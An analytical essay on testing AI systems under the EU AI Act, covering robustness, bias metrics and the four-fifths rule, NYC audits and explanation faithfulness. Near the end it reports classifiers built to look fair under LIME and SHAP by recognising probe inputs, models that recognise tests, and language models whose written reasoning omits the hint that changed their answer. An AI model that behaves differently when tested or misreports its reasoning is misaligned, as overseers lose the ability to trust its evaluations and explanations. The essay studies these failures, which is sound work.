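The robustness guide sets out six steps: choose objectives and metrics, plan experiments, run them, analyse the results, interpret them, and decide whether the system is robust enough. If it is not, the provider improves the system or the experiments and tries again until it reaches the goal. The provider sets the minimum values, and if the system can't maintain them in use, there must be a way to alert a human operator or shut the system down. Repeating the cycle makes sense during development, but reusing the same test data each time will probably make the final score too high.

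One of AESIA's examples is a system that helps police identify false crime reports. The provider takes existing reports, changes 5% of the words at random and checks how the system's answers change. The test is easy to run, but its validity is doubtful. Random replacements can change what a report means, and then perhaps the answer should change too. Real reports also differ in less random ways, for instance because the victim is upset or speaks another dialect. A second example, on a system for promoting employees, is more convincing. The expected fault is missing data, so the system lists everyone with less information than average and staff fill in the gaps.

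The section on certifying robustness points providers to new kinds of licence and an ethics seal. These licences restrict how people may use a system. They provide no evidence of how it performs and are unrelated to the mathematical certificates described above.

AESIA's accuracy guide (2025) likewise leaves the choice of metrics to the provider, who must justify them by the system's purpose and risks. It recommends comparing the system with trivial alternatives, such as one that always predicts the most common answer, though not only with those. This comparison would reveal the problem with the melanoma system that always answers "no". The guide also recommends statistical tests to check whether differences between models could be due to chance, and rules out using test data to tune a model.

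Some of the advice is outdated or inconsistent. The suggested reference models for language tasks include BERT and the first three versions of GPT, which are years out of date. For the system that identifies false crime reports, the accuracy guide uses AUROC, the probability that the system gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. The robustness guide warns that AUROC may be unsuitable when one kind of case is much rarer than the other, which could well be true of false reports.

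### Where a pass mark could work

A legal pass mark is most defensible when experts agree on the right answers, the provider knows the conditions of use, and testers can collect data in those conditions. A melanoma detector for one type of clinic and camera nearly meets all three requirements. Laboratory examination can establish whether a mole is melanoma, at least for moles that doctors remove, and doctors can agree on separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity. If the detector finds 90% of the melanomas in the test, about 140 melanomas are enough for a 95% confidence interval of 85% to 95%. Finding that many takes about 700 patients in a clinic where one in five has melanoma, but would take about 70,000 people from the general public.

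Testers can set a pass mark for robustness to natural changes on similar terms. For a speech recogniser in a call centre, they could record the background noise there and set a minimum score for calls with that noise. They could use artificial noise instead if someone had first checked that it gives similar scores, not just a similar ranking of recognisers.

A system fails a test of resistance to deliberate manipulation if attacks push it clearly below the minimum. Withstanding those attacks does not justify a pass, because a better attack might still succeed. Certificates can justify a pass, but only for the changes they cover.

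Open-ended systems, such as an assistant that summarises case files for a judge, are the furthest from being ready. Nobody can list all the inputs such an assistant will receive, and two good lawyers may disagree about what a summary should include. A standard can still require the provider to specify what should stay stable under which changes, and to report results with their uncertainty. Complying with that standard would justify presuming that the provider has declared the system's accuracy properly, but not that the level of accuracy is appropriate.

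## Measuring bias

A system's overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. To measure bias, a tester first has to decide what should be equal between the groups, then compare them.

For a system that accepts or rejects job applicants, three definitions are common:

- Equal selection rates: the system accepts the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates: the system makes each kind of mistake equally often in each group. Its false negative rate is the share of suitable applicants it rejects, and its false positive rate is the share of unsuitable applicants it accepts.
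- Equal predictive value: an accepted applicant is equally likely to be suitable, whichever group they belong to.

An employer may care most about predictive value, while a suitable applicant may care most about the false negative rate. Someone who distrusts the employer's idea of "suitable" may look only at selection rates. Each measure gives a different definition of fairness, and a system can rarely satisfy all three.

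### Why the definitions conflict

For each group, let p be the base rate (the share of applicants who are suitable), FNR the false negative rate and PPV the predictive value. Out of N applicants, the system accepts pN × (1 − FNR) suitable ones. For each of these it also accepts, on average, (1 − PPV)/PPV unsuitable ones. Dividing the number of unsuitable people it accepts by the number who applied, (1 − p)N, gives the false positive rate:

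FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates generally must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.8 and FNR is 0.2 in both groups, and each group has 1,000 applicants.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Suitable applicants accepted | 400 | 160 |
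| Unsuitable applicants accepted | 100 | 40 |
| Predictive value | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

This system passes a test of equal predictive value but fails a test of equal false positive rates. It also accepts members of group A two and a half times as often as members of group B.

Adjusting the system to remove one disparity creates another. If it accepts 160 unsuitable people from group B instead of 40, both error rates match those of group A, but the predictive value for group B falls to 50%. To equalise selection rates at 50%, it has to accept 500 people from group B, of whom at most 200 are suitable, so the predictive value can't exceed 40%. Even a system that accepts every suitable applicant and nobody else has unequal selection rates here.

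An AI system can have equal error rates and equal predictive value across groups only if the groups have the same base rates or its predictions are perfect. Providers can't count on either, so better engineering can't remove the conflict between the two measures. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, traces this conflict to mathematical results by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues.

The base rates may also be wrong. If "suitable" means that past managers rated similar employees highly, and those managers underrated people from group B, more than 20% of group B may really be suitable. The error rates and predictive value would then partly measure agreement with the managers' prejudice. Selection rates avoid this problem because a tester can calculate them without knowing who is suitable, which is probably one reason regulators like them.

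### Choosing a favourable metric

The most important metric depends on the use. In recruitment, a false negative means a suitable person misses out on a job, while in fraud detection, a false positive puts an innocent person under suspicion.

But a provider free to choose its metric can pick the one that makes its system look fairest, a practice Meding calls "fairness hacking". In the example, the provider could truthfully report equal predictive value and leave out the selection rates. If JTC 21's bias standard lets providers choose the metric, this provider could follow the standard and get the presumption of conformity for any bias provisions listed in the standard's Annex Z.

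A fairly easy remedy would be a standard that requires providers to report four counts for each group: suitable people accepted and rejected, and unsuitable people accepted and rejected. All the metrics above come from these counts, so an authority could calculate whichever metric it preferred. Providers could still argue about which differences are acceptable, but it would be harder to hide the other differences.

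### Bias tests for language models

Testers often measure bias in a language model by giving it questions or unfinished sentences, because there are no applicants whose outcomes they can count. They record whether the model favours stereotypes, or whether its answers change with a person's described background. These scores help a regulator only if they predict how the model treats people in use, and there is little direct evidence on whether they do.

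A Stanford study found that AI hiring tools can pass bias audits while still discriminating by race and role (reported in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). This is a reason not to treat a pass as proof of fairness, though it doesn't establish how many tools have this problem.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova and Eremenko, 2025) suggests that a test can miss bias because the amount of bias a model shows depends on the task. The experiment gave language models descriptions of different kinds of people and compared the models' behaviour on three tasks. When the models took on these personas and answered MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects, their scores differed negligibly and mostly at random. The models showed clearer signs of bias when they graded a user's answer, and pronounced bias when they gave advice on negotiating a salary.

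The salary advice was also a laboratory task, so nobody observed what real users were paid. But it is much closer to real use than an exam is. A provider of a careers adviser that ran only the exam could have reported almost no bias. Sorokovikova and Eremenko add that assistants with a memory may already know a user's background, so the bias can appear without users describing themselves.

A model can also get a good bias score because it is incompetent. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025), on small language models, warns that a model can appear fair but lack the ability to do its task. For example, a model that picks at random between a stereotyped sentence ending and its opposite will look perfectly neutral. A bias score therefore needs to be paired with an accuracy score, just as the melanoma detector that always answers "no" needed a measure of how many cancers it found.

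*Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, found that many widely used bias benchmarks leave out some groups or contain quirks from the way people labelled the examples, and that these faults can distort claims about fairness. These faults may partly explain why Desai and colleagues found so little agreement between bias tests.

Testing a whole recruitment tool would probably be more informative than testing only the language model it is built on. A tester could submit pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of background, and count how often the decision changes. This would detect unequal treatment of otherwise identical applications, but not a neutral-looking criterion that excludes more people from one group.

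### The four-fifths rule

In 1978, four US federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes the four-fifths rule from these Guidelines. If the selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies will generally regard this as evidence of adverse impact. An employer that accepts 50% of men and 40% of women has a ratio of exactly 0.8 and just satisfies the rule.

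*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, explains that the Guidelines counted a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer had validated it. A low ratio therefore did not make a hiring test unlawful by itself. The ratio was a quick check, and a low result led to a demand for evidence that the test was valid.

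The check is very unstable in small samples. Suppose ten people apply from each of two groups, and the employer accepts five from one and four from the other. The ratio of their acceptance rates is 0.8. If the employer accepts one fewer person from the second group, the ratio drops to 0.6.

Chance alone often produces such differences. If every applicant has an independent 50% chance of acceptance, the procedure is even-handed, but it will still fail about 56% of the time because the lower of the two groups' rates will be less than four-fifths of the higher. If one group has a 50% chance and the other 30%, the second group's rate will still reach four-fifths of the first's about 32% of the time. With 100 applicants in each group, the even-handed procedure would fail about 12% of the time, and with 1,000 it would almost never fail.

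Large samples have the opposite problem, because the ratio can be above 0.8 even when the difference is almost certainly not due to chance. If an employer accepts 50% of 10,000 men and 41% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82. The result also depends on whether the ratio compares acceptances or rejections. Acceptance rates of 98% and 90% give a ratio of 0.92, well above 0.8, but the second group is rejected five times as often.

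The EEOC never had the power to make the rule binding. In a statement of its regulatory plans, the agency acknowledges that Title VII, the main US law against job discrimination, lets it issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting (EEOC, 2026). Employers and software developers still have strong reasons to aim for 0.8, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), since a lower figure can attract investigators and serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

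### How US courts treat the ratio

Title VII sets no numerical threshold for disparate impact. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact, meaning that it disadvantages one group more than others. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

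Courts use the four-fifths rule as a guide to the first step. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), four Supreme Court justices described it as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), a federal appeals court found that Black police officers had established that a drug test had a disparate impact, although about 99% of them passed, compared with more than 99% of white officers. The ratio of the pass rates was close to 1, but the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

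A low ratio doesn't decide a case either. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because Black and Hispanic candidates had passed at well below four-fifths the rate of white candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that throwing out the results was itself discrimination, because the city had no strong basis in evidence for believing it would have been liable if it had used them.

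The Office of Legal Counsel relies on this case to argue more broadly that liability based on unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions by race to get acceptable numbers. It concluded in June 2026 that the Guidelines are unconstitutional. The worry about incentives is reasonable, because an employer can raise a ratio without improving its selection method. But under the opinion, selection procedures would also be presumed job-related instead of being shown to be valid.

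The opinion doesn't have the force of law, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out, so employers can still face these claims. The EEOC scheduled its repeal of the Guidelines for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The repeal would leave Title VII unchanged, and courts may still find the Guidelines' validation methods persuasive.

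### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's law on AI hiring tools relies on the same ratio but sets no minimum for it. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

For a tool that selects applicants, the auditor calculates the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the whole sample's median. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group rate to get an "impact ratio".

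The median is a convenient cutoff but often the wrong one. Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 500 in each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, so the audit would show no disparity. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them come from the first group, the second group's interview rate is a quarter of the first's.

To study compliance, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the public websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 employers with audit reports and 13 with notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

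These low numbers don't prove that the other employers broke the law. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides whether its tool does. Of 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell an employer that has no such tool from one that is ignoring the law.

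Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8. This may be partly because employers chose which audits to publish. In a related study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A poor result could help someone sue the employer, and the city law offers no safe harbour in return for publishing. This is one argument for legally protecting companies that test, though the law could protect them for disclosing a result without presuming that the result is good enough.

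Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024 and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. This differs less from the earlier finding than it seems to, because one audit may contain more than a dozen ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. Some of those low ratios probably arose by chance in small groups.

The data were often a bigger problem than the formula. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Suppose an audit covers 100 applicants known to be Asian, of whom the tool accepted 40, and another 50 applicants of unknown race. If all 50 were Asian, the true selection rate for Asian applicants could be anywhere from 40/150 (27%) to 90/150 (60%), depending on how many of the 50 the tool accepted. If the highest group's rate were 50%, the impact ratio could then be between 0.53 and 1.2. Using bounds like these,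 Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption behind these bounds is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of backgrounds as the others.

An employer could also rely on results pooled from other companies that used the same tool, so an audit might contain little or none of the employer's own data. If there was too little real data, the auditor could use test data instead. In some cases the test data was randomly generated scores, which give a ratio near 1 in a large enough sample no matter what the tool does.

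Enforcement did little to correct these faults. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the responsible department.

The department had reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found very little wrong. Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI, sells these audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff identified 17 potential violations, including problems with data, methods and the independence of auditors. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full but declined to start looking for violations without a complaint. A regulator that can't recognize a poor audit would probably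 also struggle to rebut a presumption of conformity based on one.

### What EU discrimination law asks

EU discrimination law sets no fixed ratio like four-fifths. It distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, and it doesn't require intent. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a group at a disadvantage. A company can justify indirect discrimination if it has a legitimate aim and uses appropriate means.

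A ratio of acceptance rates can miss direct discrimination. If a system marks women down for engineering jobs and men down for nursing jobs, it may accept both sexes at the same overall rate. The ratio would then be 1, even though the system treated many applicants of both sexes unlawfully.

A ratio of selection rates cannot establish whether a disadvantage is justified. A requirement to speak fluent German will probably exclude applicants of foreign origin at a higher rate. It may be lawful for a call centre that serves German customers but unlawful for a night cleaner, even if the selection rates are identical. A court has to consider what the job involves and whether a milder requirement would be enough.

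Measuring bias separately for each characteristic can also miss bias against people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose 100 people apply from each of four groups, and a system accepts 60 younger women, 20 older women, 20 younger men and 60 older men. The acceptance rate is 40% for women, men, younger applicants and older applicants, so the ratios of acceptance rates by sex and by age are both 1. Yet an older woman is a third as likely to be accepted as an older man. Meding notes that it is still unclear how far the EU's Court of Justice recognises discrimination based on such combinations as a separate form of discrimination.

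### How Article 10 fits in

Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that are likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Providers must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. These duties are narrower than a requirement to produce fair outcomes, and the Act does not define "bias".

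Meding points out that these duties concern the data that go into a system, whereas the usual fairness metrics measure its outputs. The Act directly regulates biased outputs mainly through the rule on feedback loops in Article 15(4), which applies only to systems that continue to learn after sale. Providers must also document the metrics they used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, but that duty doesn't set an acceptable level of impact.

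A system can meet Article 10 and still discriminate. The data may represent every group well, but the developer may choose a goal that favours one of them, such as predicting who will work the longest hours. An employer may also use the system on a very different group of applicants, or set a cut-off score the provider never tested. Meding therefore doubts that testing by the provider alone is enough.

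Following a cited standard on Article 10 should therefore support a presumption only that the provider examined the data properly, not that the system's decisions are lawful. Meding expects ordinary discrimination law to still apply to those decisions. Under that law, a claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination can shift the burden of proof to the employer. A market surveillance authority could thus presume that a recruitment tool complies with Article 10 while an employment court requires the employer using it to disprove discrimination.

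### Ratios as a screen

Simple ratios are easier to defend as a way to decide which systems need closer examination. They are easy to calculate, and when the law prescribes the formula, the provider can't pick a more flattering one. They also don't require agreement on which applicants were suitable. With 1,000 applicants in each group, flagging ratios below 0.8 will almost always catch a procedure that accepts 50% of one group and 30% of the other, and will almost never flag one that accepts 50% of each.

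The consequences of each result matter most. Under the 1978 Guidelines, a low ratio meant that the employer had to produce evidence of validity, so a false alarm led to a study but didn't bar the employer from using the procedure. A high ratio didn't prevent an applicant from suing, as the Boston case shows. If a standard made a ratio of 0.8 the pass mark, a missed case would do more harm, because authorities would have to presume that the systems the test missed were compliant.

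A screen also needs someone to act on its results. Under New York's law, an employer that published a ratio of 0.5 had no duty to explain or correct it. The sample must be large enough too, or investigators will mostly pursue differences that are due to chance. With ten applicants per group, the result is usually inconclusive.

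## Measuring explainability

A bias audit compares groups, so it does not show why the system rejected a particular applicant. That requires an explanation, and checking whether an explanation is true has proved harder than producing one.

### What the AI Act requires

Three articles of the Act call for explanations or for output that people can interpret, although explainability is not a separate area of the Commission's standardisation request.

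The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the amended text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable". A provider whose system produces no explanations could argue that this requirement does not apply, but deployers must still be able to interpret the output.

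The European Commission's *Article 14* adds that the people who oversee a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, and to disregard or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's recommendations.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer, covering the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to most of the listed uses, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge decisions. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects the right to have limited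 practical impact, partly because EU data protection law already contains an equivalent one.

A presumption of conformity can cover Articles 13 and 14, which are in Section 2, but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. An employer therefore can't answer a rejected applicant by pointing to the standard the provider followed. But the employer will usually depend on whatever explanation the provider's system supplies.

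### Faithfulness and usefulness

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation accurately represents the model's behaviour for a particular input. Usefulness is a separate property, which concerns whether the explanation helps someone judge or contest the output.

If a recruitment tool rejects someone because of her postcode but gives her lack of experience as the reason, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible. A printout of the model's million internal settings would be completely faithful but useless to her.

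The Act's wording mostly concerns whether explanations are useful. Their faithfulness also matters, because an overseer can hardly interpret an output "correctly" from a false account of what produced it.

### Deleting the inputs that are said to matter

Many explanations rank a system's inputs by importance. A common test of faithfulness removes the highest-ranked inputs and measures how the output changes.

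Suppose a system uses five inputs and gives an applicant an 80% chance of being suitable. The tester removes the input that the explanation ranks first and runs the system again, then removes the second as well, and carries on until none are left. If the ranking is right, the score should fall quickly. Two explanations of the same decision might give these results:

| Inputs removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
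|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | 80% | 50% | 35% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Explanation B | 80% | 78% | 75% | 65% | 50% | 20% |

The tester plots the score against the share of inputs removed and calculates the area under the curve. Explanation A gets 0.36 and explanation B gets 0.64, so A counts as more faithful because its area is smaller. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) uses this procedure on electrical signals, removing inputs by setting blocks of 64 measurements to zero.

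*GNN-VIEW* (2026) applied deletion tests to explanations of a weather model's forecast for Hurricane Laura, with random rankings as one of the controls. The results suggest that the explanations captured the inputs behind the forecast well.

However, most models can't run with an input missing, so the tester has to substitute a value. If the tester enters zero for an applicant's years of experience, the data may describe someone who has held three senior posts but has no work experience, a combination that never appeared in the training data. The score may fall because experience matters or because the model handles unusual inputs badly, and the tester can't tell which from the result.

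The choice of replacement value can reverse which input looks more important. For example, suppose a model's score is 2 × A + B, and in the case being tested A is 1 and B is 5. Setting A to zero lowers the score by 2 and setting B to zero lowers it by 5, so B looks more important. If the tester instead raises each input by 0.5, A raises the score by 1 and B raises it by 0.5, so A looks more important.

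In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove that, for linear models, the explanation methods that score best when the tester substitutes zeros differ from those that score best when the tester adds random noise. They also ran the deletion test on more than 15 methods with over 2,000 photographs, and the ranking of the methods depended heavily on what replaced the deleted pixels. None of the usual replacements both removed the information and left a picture that the model would treat as normal. The team designed a new replacement that does better on this trade-off.

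*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes two attempts to repair the test itself. ROAR retrains the model on the altered inputs so that they resemble its training data, while ROAD fills the gaps in the inputs with estimates. Retraining removes much of the distortion, but it produces a different model from the one on sale, and a regulator wants to know what the product relies on.

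Another risk is that developers design explanations to score well on the test. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method that directly optimises the deletion score and its counterpart, the insertion score, for which the tester restores inputs one by one. A high score on those two measures is therefore no longer independent evidence that the method is good, though it may well be. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods satisfy one measure by construction, because they guarantee what it checks, namely that the importance values add up to the change in the model's output.

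### Two sensible measures, opposite answers

Even with better replacements, testers can mean different things by "the inputs that matter". Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 95% chance of defaulting. Her file shows missed card payments, missed phone bills and a very short time in her current job. Without any of these, the estimate would be 20%. Adding either kind of missed payment, or both, would raise it to 80%, because the model treats the two as interchangeable. Adding only the short time in her job would raise it to 35%.

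One explanation names the missed card payments, and another names the short job. Sufficiency measures how much of the estimate remains when the tester keeps only the named input. The card payments do better on this measure, at 80% against 35% for the short job. Comprehensiveness measures how far the estimate falls when the tester removes only the named input, and here the short job does better. Removing it lowers the estimate to 80%, while removing the card payments changes nothing because the phone bills are still there.

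Shanklin and colleagues put eight such measures into a common mathematical form and prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order from the others. They argue that none of these measures is simply wrong, because the word "faithful" doesn't specify what claim is being made, which has to be decided from the explanation's intended use. I find this persuasive, and it makes a single faithfulness score hard to justify in a horizontal standard.

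### Methods that disagree about the same case

The best-known evidence that explanation methods disagree comes from *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), which applied six popular methods to models trained on four datasets. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, alter the inputs and measure how the output changes, without using the model's internals. LIME fits a simple linear model around the case being explained, while KernelSHAP divides the output among the inputs according to how much each contributed. The other four use gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to a small change in each input.

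One model used seven inputs to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. For ten of the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods, the two methods' rankings of these inputs were negatively correlated for several defendants. Disagreement was worse on news articles, where most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the 11 most important words in the same position.

The results for images were mixed. LIME and KernelSHAP, which worked with whole regions of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, which worked with single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

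Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered disagreements between explanation methods in their own work. In a separate survey, 86% of the answers about how to resolve these disagreements amounted to either a rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing.

Later work has explained part of this disagreement but has not removed it. Two methods may both be right if they are used to answer different questions, as in the lender example. That helps a researcher, but a provider that can choose its method can still pick the one whose result suits it better.

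### Explanations that ignore the model

A simpler check tests whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) examined methods that highlight the parts of a picture behind a model's answer. They replaced the model's learned settings, or weights, with random numbers, layer by layer, and compared the highlighting before and after. Randomising the weights destroys what the model has learned, so a faithful explanation should change a great deal.

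Plain gradients and GradCAM passed the test, but Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed because their explanations did not change. These two methods behaved much like an edge detector, which outlines the objects in a picture without using a model. Their explanations had looked convincing because the outline of a bird is a plausible explanation of the answer "bird".

The randomisation check still exposes problems with new explanation methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of an image model, and explanations from SplitLRP, one of the paper's own methods, kept a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Explanations from two other methods in the paper changed far more. The check has known shortcomings, which the paper acknowledges, and passing it proves little, since an explanation can change with the model and still be wrong. But the check needs no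 agreed definition of faithfulness, and anyone with access to the weights can run it with fairly little computation.

### Explanations that hide bias

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built classifiers that were extremely biased on real data but received innocuous explanations from both methods. The classifiers exploit the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP rely on. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) notes that those inputs often look unlike real cases. A system can therefore recognise them and behave well on them. Language models that recognise a test pose a similar problem.

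*SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) found that merely changing how a dataset groups people's ages can alter SHAP's explanations, and that someone could use this to obscure discrimination.

Even a true explanation can mislead if the provider chooses which one to give. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected job applicant might have succeeded with two more years of experience, or without the career gap she took to raise children. If both are true, an employer worried about a discrimination claim will prefer to send her the first.

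The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes that any after-the-fact explanation method is limited in what it can guarantee to an auditor, though audits that use such methods can still be worthwhile. This limit matters most when the auditor sees only the explanations. Direct tests for bias, such as paired applications, don't depend on these explanations.

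### Language models that explain themselves

A language model can write out sensible reasoning in ordinary language that has little to do with what determined its answer. Its written reasoning therefore may not replace LIME or SHAP.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by introducing a known influence on its answer. In 2025, a team at the AI company Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, a faithful explanation should have mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Both models are now well out of date, so these figures are weak evidence about current models. The method is still useful because the tester knows what changed the answer, which is rarely true of an ordinary decision.

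Another approach is to look inside the model with sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break its internal activity into separate features that people can label, such as "legal terms". *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) extends the randomisation check to these tools by applying them to language models with trained weights and with random ones. In many settings, the usual automatic scores for how well the labels fit were similar for both. The features themselves differed, with those from random models tending to respond to one or a few particular words, but the scores did not reflect this.

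In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set parts of sparse autoencoders to random values, then fixed or restricted them. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a separate experiment with artificial data, where the true features were known, three of four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features while appearing to account for 71% of the variation in the data. Sparse autoencoders may still find real features, but a good score on these measures is weak evidence for an auditor.

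### Do explanations improve decisions?

Usefulness seems easier to measure, since a tester can give people a task with and without explanations and compare their decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite two studies with unfavorable results. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that supposedly interpretable models can make people worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes. Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists did not understand explanation tools well and could not use them effectively to find faults.

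The choice of measure matters here too. Suppose a system advises on 200 job applications and is right about 160. Without explanations, the staff accept 90% of its good advice and 60% of its bad advice. With explanations, they trust it more and accept 95% of the good and 80% of the bad.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted, of 160 | 144 | 152 |
| Bad advice reversed, of 40 | 16 | 8 |
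| Correct final decisions, of 200 | 160 | 160 |

With explanations, staff caught only half as many of the system's mistakes, yet a provider could truthfully report that explanations increased trust and left accuracy unchanged. Article 14 requires human oversight so that people catch such mistakes. A user test for oversight therefore has to include cases the system gets wrong and report how many of them people catch.

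User tests also can't replace a check on faithfulness. If the system is usually right, a persuasive but false explanation may raise users' confidence and even their accuracy. Users will then be least prepared for the cases in which the system is wrong.

### What ISO/IEC TS 6254 offers

The main international document on explainability is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification published in September 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It describes which explanation methods suit which people and purposes throughout a system's life. It offers a "non-exhaustive taxonomy and list of approaches" that organisations can use to comply with regulation. The clause on methods is about 25 pages long, and the clause on evaluating explanations is about two pages long.

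It is a helpful map of the field, but as guidance it cannot support a presumption of conformity.

In its draft of March 2025, ISO/IEC allowed an explanation to be either a rationale, which identifies what affected the decision, or a justification, which gives information sufficient to reach the decision, whether or not the system used it. If a European standard adopted this definition, a provider whose tool rejected a job applicant because of her postcode could perhaps cite her lack of experience instead, provided that this would have been enough to reject her. A standard for Article 13 should say which of the two it requires, and for contested decisions it should surely be the rationale.

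The draft also defined two testable properties. "Behavioural accuracy" is how well the outcomes that follow from an explanation match the system's actual decisions. "Simulatability" is people's ability to work out the output by applying the stated criteria in their heads.

### Can a standard do without a faithfulness score?

One answer to the measurement problem is to require disclosure and user testing without scoring faithfulness. American credit law offers some support for this. Lenders that refuse credit must state the principal reasons, and under the official interpretation of the rules, these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The interpretation does not prescribe a single method for choosing the reasons. So a law can require accurate reasons without scoring their faithfulness, although this doesn't show how accurate lenders' stated reasons are.

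A lender's choice of method can also change the reasons it gives. Shanklin and colleagues explain that the official interpretation gives two examples of acceptable methods. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Suppose an applicant scores 10 points for income and 10 for credit history. People who only just passed average 14 for income and 18 for credit history, so under the first method her main reason is credit history, where she is 8 points below average. All applicants average 20 and 17, so under the second method it is income, where she is 10 points below. Unless the lender tells her which comparison it used, she may try to improve the wrong factor.

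Providers have to disclose how they produced an explanation. A standard could require them to name the method, the comparison it makes and the question it is meant to answer. It could also require results from deletion tests, which replace parts of the input and measure how the output changes, for at least two kinds of replacement. The standard could require all this without agreement on the best measure of explainability. An authority could then rerun the explanation with other settings and check whether the stated reasons stay the same.

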